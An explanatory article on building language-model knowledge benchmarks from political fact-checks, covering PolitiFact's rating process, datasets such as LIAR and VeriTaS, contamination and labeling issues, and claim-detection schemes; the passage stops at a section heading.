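# Testing what language models know with fact-checked political claims

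## What fact-checkers publish and what a memory test borrows from it

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from very large collections of it, and it picks up facts along the way, such as who governed a state in a given year or roughly how many jobs an economy added. To measure how many facts a model holds, and how reliably, researchers need questions whose answers somebody has already worked out. They can get these from professional fact-checkers, journalists who examine statements by politicians and other public figures and publish a judgement on each. A researcher can give a model one of those statements, ask how true it is, and compare the reply with the journalists' judgement.

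A claim is a statement about the world that evidence could show to be true or false. A fact-check is a published article in which a fact-checker examines a claim and gives it a verdict, which is a rating on whatever scale the organisation uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Here the key consists of labels that researchers derive from the verdicts. In-memory knowledge means the facts a model can use without searching the web or reading supplied documents. Many papers call it parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

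### From a convention speech to a rating

Much of this work draws on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The Tampa Bay Times started it in 2007 as an election-year project, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute has owned it since 2018, according to an assessment for the International Fact-Checking Network (Bigot, 2020, *PolitiFact*). One PolitiFact fact-check is unusually easy to follow from start to finish because an outside journalist watched the editors rate it.

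On August 28, 2012, Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, told the Republican convention about Boeing, which had opened an aircraft plant in the state. She asked what Obama "and his National Labor Relations Board" had done about it, and answered, "They sued this iconic American company." The board is the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions.

Jon Greenberg (2012) checked the claim in *Nikki Haley ties Obama to Boeing labor dispute*. Haley's spokesman told him that Obama was responsible for the board because the president appoints its members. William Gould, a former chair of the board, told him that it was an independent agency and that the White House was surely not involved. Greenberg also drew on the board's announcements, newspaper reports and an earlier PolitiFact ruling on a similar claim by Mitt Romney. He found that the board's general counsel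 had opened a hearing process against Boeing in April 2011, alleging that the company had put the plant in South Carolina to punish a union. The union later struck a deal with Boeing and dropped its complaint, so the case never reached the board members. Nobody had filed a lawsuit, and Greenberg found no sign that the White House had intervened, but Obama had appointed the general counsel. Greenberg suggested a rating of Half True.

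Three editors then met to decide the rating. Justin Peters of the Columbia Journalism Review sat in and described the meeting in *How ‘half true’ happens* (2012). PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, read out the "ruling statement", the exact assertion under judgement, and went through a checklist. The editors agreed that the statement was not literally true, since a complaint is not a suit. They thought there might be another way to read it, because "sued" could be shorthand for something close to a lawsuit, and it is not unreasonable to hold a president to account for an agency. They confirmed that they had contacted Haley and considered how PolitiFact had ruled on similar statements, which was apparently Half True. Adair asked his colleagues about that rating. One thought it was right because Obama had no direct hand in the case, the other agreed, and they rated the statement Half True. The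 article was dated August 30.

PolitiFact describes the procedure slightly differently in a passage that Bigot reproduces. The reporter and an assigning editor first agree on a rating, then two more editors join them and the three editors vote, with two votes enough to decide. Lucas Graves, a researcher who attended 25 of these meetings, found that the panels strongly preferred unanimity and usually reached it. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* reports from his work that meetings often took 10 to 15 minutes, a few ran to hours, and PolitiFact once had to replace a panelist who could not decide. Readers cannot tell from a published Half True whether the editors agreed easily or split two to one.

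The editors choose among six ratings, which make up the Truth-O-Meter. These are the official definitions, as Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, set them out:

| Rating | The statement ... |
|---|---|
| True | is "accurate and there's nothing significant missing" |
| Mostly True | is "accurate but needs clarification or additional information" |
| Half True | is "partially accurate" but omits important details or "takes things out of context" |
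| Mostly False | has some truth in it but "ignores critical facts that would give a different impression" |
| False | is "not accurate" |
| Pants on Fire | is "not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim" |

PolitiFact's rating scale has changed slightly over the years. The first published version, in Adair (2007), *Behind the Meter*, defined a Half True statement as "accurate" but missing important details. The definition had loosened to "partially accurate" by the time of Adair (2011), *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter*, which still used Barely True for the rating now called Mostly False. Anyone who pools verdicts from PolitiFact's whole history is combining ratings made under both wordings.

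### What goes into the test and what stays behind

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. For each fact-check, they stored a typical set of information: the statement, who made it and when, the verdict, and the article's publication date, topic tags, web address and full text. When they tested a model's memory, they showed it only the statement and who had made it.

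For the Boeing case, that would leave Haley's name and one sentence, to the effect that Obama and "his National Labor Relations Board" sued Boeing for opening a plant in South Carolina. PolitiFact assembled that sentence from Haley's question and her answer. That would leave out Gould's interview, the difference between a hearing and a suit, the reason the editors settled on Half True, and the rest of the speech.

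Researchers have a good reason to leave out the fact-checkers' reasoning. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, noticed that journalists' tone gives away the verdict. One article described a statistic as having a "handy effect", and a program could learn to react to such phrases without checking anything. The surrounding speech tends to be left out because the usual record has no field for it. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, includes a "context" with each statement, but it names the venue, such as a presidential announcement speech, and omits the sentences before and after.

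Many organisations also publish their results in ClaimReview, a machine-readable format for the claim, speaker, date and verdict. This lets researchers collect results from hundreds of publishers. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) gathered about 398,000 such records, dated 2016 to 2026, in *VeriTaS*. The records contain no justification for the rating, and only 13.3% link to the place where the claim appeared. The claim text is often an incomplete sentence or gives away the verdict. Researchers have to get any further details from the fact-checking article.

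### Memory, search and supplied evidence

The same claim can be used in different tests, depending on what information the model has, and DeVerna and colleagues ran several on the same PolitiFact claims. In a test from memory, the model has the claim, the speaker's name and whatever it retained from training. In a test with search, it can also consult the web, where it may well find PolitiFact's own article on the claim. In a test with supplied evidence, the researchers provide the material. DeVerna and colleagues used a system that retrieved short summaries of fact-checks, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model was given the answer whenever the system found the right summary. A good score on this test is evidence that the system finds the right summary and the model reads it properly, but it is little evidence of what the model knew beforehand.

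A test from memory comes closer, but it depends on dates. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a main cutoff of September 2021. Haley's speech, the dispute behind it and Greenberg's article all date from long before that, so GPT-4's training data may have included any of them, even the verdict. For a claim from 2022, the model has to rely on older facts or guess. PolitiFact's editors rate a statement on the information available when the speaker made it, which may differ from what a model learned later.

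### Why researchers use fact-checkers' work

Vlachos and Riedel pointed out that journalism provides statements that are already labeled, so researchers only have to choose the ones that suit the task. The archives are also large, and PolitiFact's alone contained 25,224 items when DeVerna and colleagues collected it.

The claims also come from real debates, television adverts, interviews and tweets, where politicians were trying to persuade people. Before 2017, work on detecting deception relied heavily on text that researchers had paid people to invent, such as fake hotel reviews. Wang objected that a system trained this way might do poorly on genuine text.

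The verdicts also come from people with relevant training. Wang read a random sample of PolitiFact's analyses to see whether he agreed with them, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. This measure discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two judges always agree. The score is high, but people are more likely to agree with a reporter's verdict when they have just read the argument for it than when they start from the statement alone.

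FactCheck.org, another large American site, doesn't rate claims on a scale, so it gives researchers no rating to copy. Its former director Brooks Jackson, quoted by Ballotpedia, argued that for statements between clearly true and provably false there is "no agreed method for determining the precise degree of mendacity". His objection applies to categories like PolitiFact's six, whose tidiness is probably part of the reason PolitiFact appears in so many benchmarks.

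### A verdict on an occasion, a question about knowledge

The recurring difficulty in this subject is that fact-checkers judge a statement someone made on a particular occasion, while researchers use a memory test to find out what a model knows. A verdict and a test result can therefore differ even when everybody has the facts right.

PolitiFact documented an example in January 2012, when Obama said in his State of the Union address that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and more in the previous year than in any year since 2005. The reporter Louis Jacobson had the line in advance and finished checking it by early afternoon. Obama's numbers were right, since private employers had added almost 3.16 million jobs and 2011 was their best year since 2005.

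The editors still could not choose between Half True and Mostly True, because they wanted to see how directly Obama would credit his own policies. Adair (2012), in *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter*, describes each of them switching sides and regrets that the scale has no setting for five-eighths true. The advance text arrived about 20 minutes before the speech. Just before the jobs figures, Obama mentioned losses "before our policies were in full effect", so the editors settled on Half True. The next morning, after hearing from readers, they decided they had read too much into the passage and changed the rating to Mostly True.

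PolitiFact keeps the original article in its archive, so anyone can compare it with the revised version, *Have private-sector jobs grown by 3 million in 22 months* (Jacobson, 2012). Both give the same employment figures, but the editors changed their judgment of how much credit Obama was claiming. If a model had been tested that week, the answer "Half True" would have been correct on the evening of the speech and wrong the next day, even if the model had not changed.

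In PolitiFact's first couple of years, Adair writes, a politician who said that jobs had risen under a governor got a True if the numbers matched. From about 2011 the editors also rated the implied credit, and many such claims got a Half True because economists give a single executive only modest influence over employment. Two claims of the same kind, equally well supported by the statistics, can therefore have different labels because PolitiFact judged them in different years. PolitiFact later worried that it was relying on context too often. According to the American Press Institute, that was partly why it introduced the questions about literal truth and other readings that the editors asked about Haley's claim. The institute also reports Adair's view that these questions helped the staff avoid rating a factually true statement as false to some degree.

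Another problem with the Boeing claim is that a model could know everything in Greenberg's article and still be marked wrong. It might well answer "False", since nobody sued Boeing and the president seems to have had no part in the case. The editors themselves began by agreeing that the sentence was not literally true. A model that knew nothing about the dispute and picked the middle of the scale as a cautious default would get the point.

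### The datasets since 2014

Vlachos and Riedel, who built the first public dataset of this kind, tried to exclude the claims most exposed to the problem. They examined 221 fact-checked statements from PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 and kept 106. The rejected statements included predictions and claims about causes, such as a claim that a particular law deserved credit for a statistic. Under that rule, PolitiFact's editors would not have faced the question that split them over Obama's jobs figures.

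A hundred statements are too few to train or compare systems on. Wang's LIAR (2017) is much larger, with 12,836 short PolitiFact statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, along with each speaker's party, job and home state. Wang used it to train classifiers to predict the rating from wording and speaker details, not to test knowledge. The best classifier reached about 27% accuracy on six labels, against 21% for always guessing the most common one. He also included ratings from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which grades whether a politician has been consistent, and changed "no flip" to "true" and "full flop" to "false". Some "true" labels in LIAR therefore mean only that a politician had not changed position. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) reports entries in the test portion that assert nothing, such as "On banning earmarks", and these probably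 come from the Flip-O-Meter. DeVerna and colleagues removed 298 Flip-O-Meter items from their own collection.

By 2023 models had been trained on much of the web, and researchers' worry shifted to whether the training data already contained the answers. Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between roughly the end of September 2021 and November 2022, after GPT-4's main training cutoff. Its mix of labels is very different from LIAR's, with 1,067 statements rated False and only 48 rated True. The same year, Schlichtkrull and colleagues released AVeriTeC, which addressed a related leak in tests that supply evidence, where some of the evidence dates from after the claim. The newest of these datasets, VeriTaS (2026), has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, many of them with images or video. An automated process prepares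 the claims from ClaimReview records and the articles behind them. Rothermel and colleagues have committed to adding new claims to it every quarter until at least the end of 2028, so that researchers can keep testing models on claims more recent than their training data.

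## From a published fact-check to a test item, step by step

A researcher can turn a fact-check into a test question by simply copying the claim and the rating from a website. DeVerna and colleagues did roughly that with PolitiFact's archive. Rothermel and colleagues built VeriTaS in seven stages, and in the later ones language models rewrite the claims and assign the labels. Copied claims keep the fact-checkers' wording, including its gaps. Having models rewrite them makes the questions cleaner, but anyone who uses those questions has to trust the models' rewriting and labeling.

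### Copying PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna and colleagues wrote a program that saved all 25,224 entries in PolitiFact's online list. They then removed 613: the 298 Flip-O-Meter items; 55 fact-checks in Spanish, which their software could not read reliably; and 260 with a problem in the article. Among those 260 articles, 148 came back empty, 12 had fewer than 200 characters, and 100 were lost to data-collection errors. That left 24,611 claims.

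DeVerna and colleagues removed claims with missing articles because they needed the text for their tests with supplied evidence, though not for the test from memory. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarise each article, and they gave it PolitiFact's verdict to steer it towards the reasoning behind the rating. Two people compared 100 summaries with the originals. One called all of them faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. The final collection has 24,451 summaries, 160 fewer than the number of claims. Exactly 160 articles were empty or very short, so they were probably counted in one total but not the other. The gap is too small to affect any score.

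To save money, the researchers drew a random half of each year's claims for the cheaper models, and about half of those for models with reasoning or web search. After they dropped claims on which any model had returned an error, 12,275 claims remained in the larger set and 6,137 in the smaller. The smaller set has 1,931 claims rated False and 821 rated Pants on Fire, but only 639 rated True. Those proportions depend on which claims PolitiFact chose to check, so they don't show how often politicians tell the truth.

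Each label is PolitiFact's verdict, with all six levels kept. Nobody rewrote the statements, so the items vary a good deal. Congresswoman Sarah Jacobs's claim that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each" makes a reasonable question as it stands. Another item reads "Video shows Elon Musk saying Oreos are 'satanic'", with "Viral image" as its source and Pants on Fire as its label. The model gets no video or image, so it can only judge whether such a video is likely to be genuine. The collection has 4,759 different sources, some of which are entries like "Facebook posts" rather than people, and many of the claims did not come from politicians.

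### From 398,000 records to 36,000 scored claims

VeriTaS starts from ClaimReview records. The number of records falls steeply from stage to stage, partly because of rejections and partly because Rothermel and colleagues left some records unprocessed at several stages when they already had enough data. The third column below gives each drop minus the rejections they report, so it is approximate, but most of it should be records not yet processed.

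| Stage | Rejected | Rest of the fall, mostly unprocessed | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect ClaimReview records | 1,200 | – | 398,000 |
| 2. Keep credible publishers | 64,000 | – | 335,000 |
| 3. Download the articles | 16,000 | 111,000 | 208,000 |
| 4. Find the original posts | 105,000 | 9,000 | 94,000 |
| 5. Rewrite the claims | 480 | 21,500 | 72,000 |
| 6. Standardise the verdicts | 318 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
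| 7. Write corrected versions | at least 10,600 of 32,000 | – | 17,000 corrected claims |

The records come from a Google search service for fact-checks and from Data Commons, an open data repository. Rothermel and colleagues then download each record again from the publisher's site to get the latest version. This should catch later rating changes, such as PolitiFact's overnight change to its rating of Obama's jobs claim. They throw out about 1,200 records in which the claim is dated after the fact-check.

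The records name 848 publishers. A publisher counts as credible if it has signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network or belongs to the equivalent European network. Nobody assesses the individual articles, so the benchmark repeats any mistakes accredited fact-checkers make. The third stage is to download the articles and use a small language model to remove advertisements and cookie notices.

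The fourth stage looks for the place where the claim originally appeared, and it rejects by far the most records, more than half of those that reach it. If a record has no link, a language model searches the article for one, including links to archived copies. The program also skips videos longer than five minutes. These rules probably leave the collection with more social media posts and fewer speeches, because a line from a convention speech may have no post behind it and the recording is usually too long. Facebook accounts for 38.4% of the places where the released claims appeared, and X for 20.5%.

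At the fifth stage, language models choose up to four relevant images or videos and write a new version of the claim. GPT-5.2 handles most claims, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handles those with video. The model receives the fact-check article, the original post, the speaker's name and the date. The new version must make sense alone and be in the original language. Because the model has seen the fact-check, the new wording could easily give away the answer. Other models therefore check for that, for missing images and for claims of more than 70 words, and they reject only 480 claims.

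### Five scores in place of a rating

Fact-checkers use ratings such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios", and many of these mix several judgements together. Rothermel and colleagues replace them with scores from -1 to 1, where 0 means that there is not enough information to decide:

- Media authenticity covers whether an image or video is genuine or fabricated.
- Media contextualisation covers whether the claim presents the image or video as what it really is.
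- Veracity covers whether the text of the claim is true.
- Context coverage covers whether the claim leaves out something that would change the impression it gives.
- Integrity is the lowest of the scores for media contextualisation, veracity and context coverage.

A claim with an integrity score above one third counts as "intact", and one below minus one third counts as "compromised". Authenticity does not directly affect integrity. A claim that includes a fabricated picture can be intact if it makes clear that the picture is fabricated. A claim that presents a genuine photograph of one flood as showing another is compromised.

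Four models assign the scores: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. (A newer Gemini model replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro for the 2026 batch.) Each model uses the fact-checking article to rate the claim on each property in order, on a seven-level scale. The final score is the average of the four ratings, and a claim is excluded if the ratings differ by more than 1. The models can also stop before rating every property. For example, they don't rate the veracity of a claim that clearly misuses a photograph.

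Separate scores would have suited Obama's jobs claim, where the editors accepted the figures and argued about the credit. A claim like that could get a high score for veracity and a lower one for context coverage. In practice, only 192 of the 12,453 compromised claims in the released set fail on context coverage. Another 6,539 fail on veracity, and the remaining 5,700 or so on a misused image or video. In the smaller PolitiFact sample, by contrast, 907 of 6,137 claims are rated Half True, which PolitiFact defines partly by missing context. One reason for the difference may be that viral posts are false more often than politicians' statistics. Another may be that the models mark a misleading claim as untrue before they get to the question about context.

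### Making true claims out of false ones

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview records yield an intact claim. On a test made from the rest, a model could get nearly everything right by always answering "false".

VeriTaS solves this by correcting false claims, which it calls rectification. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received an explanation of what was wrong with each claim and wrote about 32,000 corrected versions, keeping the images and videos. Haley's claim is too old for VeriTaS, but it can illustrate the step. A corrected version might be that an official at the National Labor Relations Board opened a case against Boeing in 2011 over its South Carolina plant. That is accurate, but Haley would not have wanted to say it at a convention, and judging it requires slightly different knowledge.

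Language models then run more checks on the corrected claims. One is whether the text still fits the image. Another is whether anybody would plausibly share the claim, and 7,300 failed this because they were too specific or too dull. The four models scored the rest again, found 178 that were still not intact, and disagreed too much on 3,100. These rejections would leave about 21,000 claims, but only 17,000 came out, so some presumably failed the image check. Each corrected claim replaces its original, so the two versions never appear side by side.

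The released set has 25 quarterly batches of 1,000 claims, from the beginning of 2020 to March 2026. Each batch has equal numbers of intact and compromised claims. Rothermel and colleagues gave preference to claims that were intact from the start, but had only 147 of them to examine separately. A language model therefore wrote almost all of the 12,453 true claims in VeriTaS, and nobody had ever said them in public.

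The test would be seriously flawed if models could recognise a corrected claim by its style. To check this, Rothermel and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the 147 original intact claims and 300 corrected ones. GPT-5.2 put 71.4% of the originals and 66.3% of the corrected claims in the right category, and Gemini 3 Pro put 88.4% and 83.7%. Both models did worse on the corrected claims, which should have been easier if their style had given the answer away. However, GPT-5.2's errors on the corrected claims were smaller on average, which is some evidence the other way. The researchers also did not tell the models to look for stylistic clues or train a system to find them, and they accept that someone who tried might succeed.

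VeriTaS is also much broader than a test of political knowledge. It covers claims on any subject and includes 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. English accounts for 39% of the claims, followed by Spanish and Hindi. To test what models remember about politics, a researcher would have to select the political claims and decide how to handle those that depend on a picture.

Usually only the latest batch is suitable for a clean test, because models do worse on claims from after their knowledge cutoff. Even some of these claims are already familiar to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, a 2026 study of such "dynamic" benchmarks, estimates that 17% to 29% of post-cutoff claims may still be contaminated.

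### What the human check covers

To check the scores on 204 claims, at least two native or very fluent speakers of the language read each claim's original fact-check and scored the claim by the same procedure as the models. Rothermel and colleagues first used 12 annotators with computer science degrees, then recruited 46 people online and kept the 24 who passed a ten-question test and a review of their work.

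With the integrity scores sorted into three bins (compromised, uncertain and intact), people and models agreed on 97.5% of the claims and disagreed on about five. With all seven levels, they agreed on 69.1%, so the models are much better at identifying the correct side of the scale than the exact position on it.

The figure is good, but the researchers discarded annotations that differed by more than 1, at least in the first round, which removed some of the hardest cases. The annotators also started from the same article as the models. Agreement between the two is therefore evidence that the models understood the fact-check, but not that the fact-checker was right.

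Agreement also varies a lot between the properties. It was 97.8% for veracity but 72.8% for media authenticity, where people and models had trouble with staged scenes and screenshots of fake images. It was 99.1% for context coverage, but almost every claim that gets this far has a positive score, so a model that always gave one would agree with people nearly as often.

Using four models instead of one made only a modest difference. Individual models agreed with people on 95.7% to 97.1% of claims in three bins. But the average of all four had smaller errors, which matters more for a benchmark that scores answers by their distance from the label.

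### Language models on both sides of the test

GPT-5.2 rewrites claims for VeriTaS, writes corrected versions and helps to set the labels, but it is also one of the models that Rothermel and colleagues test. Llama 4 Maverick also helps to set the labels and is tested. If models from the same few companies tend to misread an article in the same way, the average will include the mistake, and the rule that removes disagreements will not catch it. A tested model that makes the same mistake may then be marked correct.

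Several things make this less of a concern. Setting labels with the fact-check at hand is quite different from taking the test from memory. The human check found few errors of this kind. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Llama 4 Maverick came first on the latest batch, so helping to set the labels did not give them a decisive advantage.

Rothermel and colleagues also regenerated 689 claims from the last quarter of 2025, using Gemini models instead of the GPT models for claims without video. The new versions made the same assertions in slightly different words, and their integrity scores hardly changed. But the same four models did the scoring, so the experiment does not test whether a different panel would have reached the same verdicts, and it supports the rewriting more than the labels.

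In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and rewrite it as statements that make sense alone. Two fact-checking researchers judged whether 100 of these statements did make sense alone, and agreed 87% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.255. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are "yes", which is also the problem with the 99.1% for context coverage.

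The PolitiFact crawl largely avoids this dependence when researchers use it as a memory test. The statement and the label both come from PolitiFact, and the test includes GPT-3.5's summaries only if the researchers supply them as evidence. This gives the crawl an advantage over the more polished dataset for testing only whether a model can reproduce a fact-checker's verdict.

### Fewer fact-checks to draw on

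Both datasets depend on journalists continuing to publish fact-checks, and VeriTaS also depends on publishers continuing to tag them with ClaimReview. The main benefit of tagging used to be that Google highlighted the fact-check in its search results. In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out this feature because it was "not commonly used in Search". In September, it also removed ClaimReview from the tools that show site owners how their markup performs.

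Anyone can still use the format, as Poynter (2025) pointed out, and publishers had tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks with it by then. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* documentation still describes both the search service that supplies VeriTaS and the feed to Data Commons. But publishers now have less reason to add the tag, so the number of records could shrink faster than the number of fact-checks.

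Rothermel and colleagues found that the quarterly count of ClaimReview records rose until early 2025 and has declined since. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which keeps a worldwide list of fact-checking projects, counted 437 active ones in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 began. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

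Money is the main difficulty. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025 but kept it running elsewhere. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, Meta provided an average of 34.3% of revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% a year earlier. Revenue fell at 45.3% of the organisations, and 38.3% cut staff. The British fact-checker Full Fact also lost all or most of its funding from Google and funds that Google supports, which had come to more than £1 million the year before (Full Fact, 2025).

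In June 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) still described the losses as incremental. By September, Meta was testing a system in Latin America called Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company had suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Two days later, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (Geo News, 2026) covered an appeal from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

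VeriTaS is unlikely to run out of claims soon. Based on the losses at each stage, a batch of 1,000 claims needs about 4,000 ClaimReview records, and publishers have supplied an average of nearly 10,000 a quarter since 2016. A change in the mix of claims is a more immediate risk. The news agency AFP checked 24.8% of the claims in VeriTaS, while no other organisation checked as many as 6%. If AFP cut back, the next batches would cover different countries and subjects, and that alone could change a model's score. The PolitiFact crawl would have no other publisher to draw on if PolitiFact cut back.

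## Which statements in a speech can be checked, and which are chosen

Every claim in PolitiFact's archive comes from something longer, such as a speech, a debate or a page of posts, and most of the surrounding sentences were never fact-checked. Some of them can't be confirmed or refuted with evidence. Others are factual claims that no journalist had the time or inclination to check. Researchers call the search for checkable sentences claim detection. They call a claim check-worthy if it is checkable and matters enough to the public to be worth checking.

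### Four sentences from a governor's speech

In his 2022 address to Alaska's legislature, Governor Mike Dunleavy talked about crime and about SB 91, a state law he had wanted to get rid of. Four consecutive sentences show how mixed ordinary political speech is:

| What Dunleavy said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Three years earlier he had "declared war on criminals" and asked legislators to repeal the law's "catch-and-release policies" | Mixture: the request is on record, but the war is rhetoric and "catch-and-release" is an opponent's name for the policies |
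| "With the help of many of you, we got it done." | Fact, for anyone who knows what "it" is |
| "Policies do matter." | Opinion |
| The overall crime rate fell by 10% in 2019 and "another 18.5 percent in 2020" | Fact, with figures |

In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) use this passage in their instructions for people who label governors' speeches. They count "we got it done" as checkable because the sentence before it explains what the legislators did. The other rows follow from their definitions.

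Sorting the sentences one at a time, though, can miss a claim that several of them imply together. Dunleavy said "Policies do matter" just before he gave the crime figures, so his listeners probably took him to mean that repealing the law had brought crime down. That implied claim is the most interesting one in the passage. PolitiFact's editors had the same problem when Obama seemed to take credit for new jobs.

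The passage contains no promise or prediction. Another governor in the same collection promised, "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." A fact-checker can see in a few years whether the roads were fixed, but can't rate the promise on the day of the speech. PolitiFact tracks campaign promises on separate meters, such as the Obameter, rather than on the Truth-O-Meter. Predictions can't be rated on the day either, but a fact-checker can sometimes check their source. If a politician says that a research institute expects school funding to fall by 5%, a fact-checker can check whether the institute published that forecast.

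### Two early ways of sorting sentences

The best-known early system for finding claims is ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, describe the data behind it, which consists of 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Paid annotators, mostly students, gave each sentence one of three labels:

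- Non-factual, for opinions, promises and many questions, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program." About 66% of the sentences got this label.
- Unimportant factual, for facts that the public would not care to check, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister." About 10% fell here.
- Check-worthy factual, for facts that the public would want checked, such as "My opponent opposed the missile defenses." This was the remaining 24%.

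Researchers still use these labels, for example in *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which looks for check-worthy claims inside hate speech. The labels are not easy to apply. Annotators could skip a sentence when they were unsure, and the 101 most reliable annotators skipped about a fifth of the sentences at least once. One of the two sentences they skipped most often was Ross Perot's warning that a trade agreement with Mexico would produce "a giant sucking sound" of departing jobs. The sentence is 77 words long and mixes a description of the agreement with a prediction. It was labelled check-worthy, although the guidelines class a candidate's statements about their own plans as non-factual.

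Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, objected to having annotators judge importance at all. They developed their scheme with Full Fact, whose staff knew how quickly importance changes. Claims about the European Union, for instance, mattered much more in Britain after the 2016 referendum. The researchers left that judgement to fact-checkers and asked 80 volunteers only what kind of statement each sentence was. The sentences came from the subtitles of political television programmes, and a majority of volunteers agreed on 4,080 of them:

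| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "Give it all to them, I really don't mind." | 54.8% |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax." | 23.3% |
| Quantity, past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | 9.9% |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 | 4.4% |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | 3.0% |
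| Correlation or causation | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility." | 2.6% |
| Laws or rules of operation | How many children one adult may look after in the UK | 1.9% |

The volunteers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Nearly 40% of the disagreements were between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", so they had most trouble deciding whether a sentence made a claim at all. Claims about quantities are easier to recognise, partly because they tend to contain numbers.

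To train a program, the researchers then merged the categories into two, counting quantities, causes, laws and predictions as claims and everything else as non-claims. This raised alpha to 0.53. Counting only quantities as claims, and leaving out predictions and personal experience altogether, gave 0.70. But Full Fact's staff were more worried about missing claims than about reading a few extra sentences, so the researchers used the broader definition.

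Even that version excludes statements about what a politician supports, which fall under "other" and so count as non-claims. By this rule, "My opponent opposed the missile defenses" is not a claim, while ClaimBuster uses it as a model example of one worth checking. A benchmark builder who uses either dataset also adopts its rules about which statements count.

### Three routes to the same label

Ni and colleagues tried to settle the definition of a factual claim and then have a language model do most of the labeling. They define a factual claim as a statement that "explicitly presents some verifiable facts". A fact is verifiable if the sentence is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what to look up. "Birmingham is small" is too vague, "Birmingham is small compared to London" is doubtful, and a version that mentions population size is specific enough. An opinion can count as a claim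 if it contains a fact, so a false statement about a medicine still counts when it begins with "I believe".

Their system, AFaCTA, puts each sentence to the model in three ways, along with the sentences just before and after it:

1. The model says yes or no, without explaining, to whether the sentence contains objective information.
2. It separates the objective part from the subjective part, writes out the fact, and considers whether someone could verify it. It then tries to place the fact in a category adapted from Konstantinovskiy's list.
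3. It writes one argument that the sentence contains objective information and one that it doesn't. It then judges between the two arguments twice, in opposite orders, because models tend to favour an argument for its position.

The first two answers are worth one vote each, and the two judgements in the debate are worth half a vote each. A sentence with more than 1.5 of the three votes counts as a claim. The system accepts a label automatically only when the vote is unanimous, at 0 or 3, and passes the rest to a person.

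In an example from Ni and colleagues, a governor said, "We are so thankful that we haven't suffered any loss of life." In the second step, GPT-4 set aside the gratitude and extracted the claim that nobody had died in the recent storms. In the debate, however, it argued both sides about a neighbouring sentence on disaster declarations instead, though it still picked the correct side. The surrounding text helps a model work out what words like "it" and "we" refer to, but it can also lead the model to judge the wrong sentence.

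The main test used 816 sentences from four governors' speeches given in 2022. Two doctoral students labeled them independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, and then settled their differences by discussion. They judged 521 of the sentences to be factual claims. GPT-4's results depended heavily on whether its votes were unanimous:

| Sentences | Share of the test | GPT-4 accuracy | Average accuracy of the two experts |
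|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| Unanimous votes | 48.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Split votes | 51.2% | 74.6% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 made about 112 mistakes, only six of them on sentences where its votes were unanimous. People could therefore leave about half the work to GPT-4 and lose very little accuracy. The comparison with the experts slightly favors them, since the correct answers came from their own discussion.

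Much of the benefit comes from asking in different ways, because a model can repeat the same mistake each time it gets the same question. When Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 reason through the simple yes-or-no question 11 times, all 11 answers agreed on 58% of the sentences, but only 84% of those unanimous answers were right.

By this definition, 64% of the sentences in the test contain a claim. The figure was 34% in ClaimBuster, counting both important and unimportant facts, and 17% in Full Fact's two-way version. Governors reporting on their year in office probably state more facts than guests on a television programme. But much of the difference must come from the definitions, because Ni and colleagues count specific promises, and opinions that contain facts, as claims.

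### Opinions with facts in them, and vague quantities

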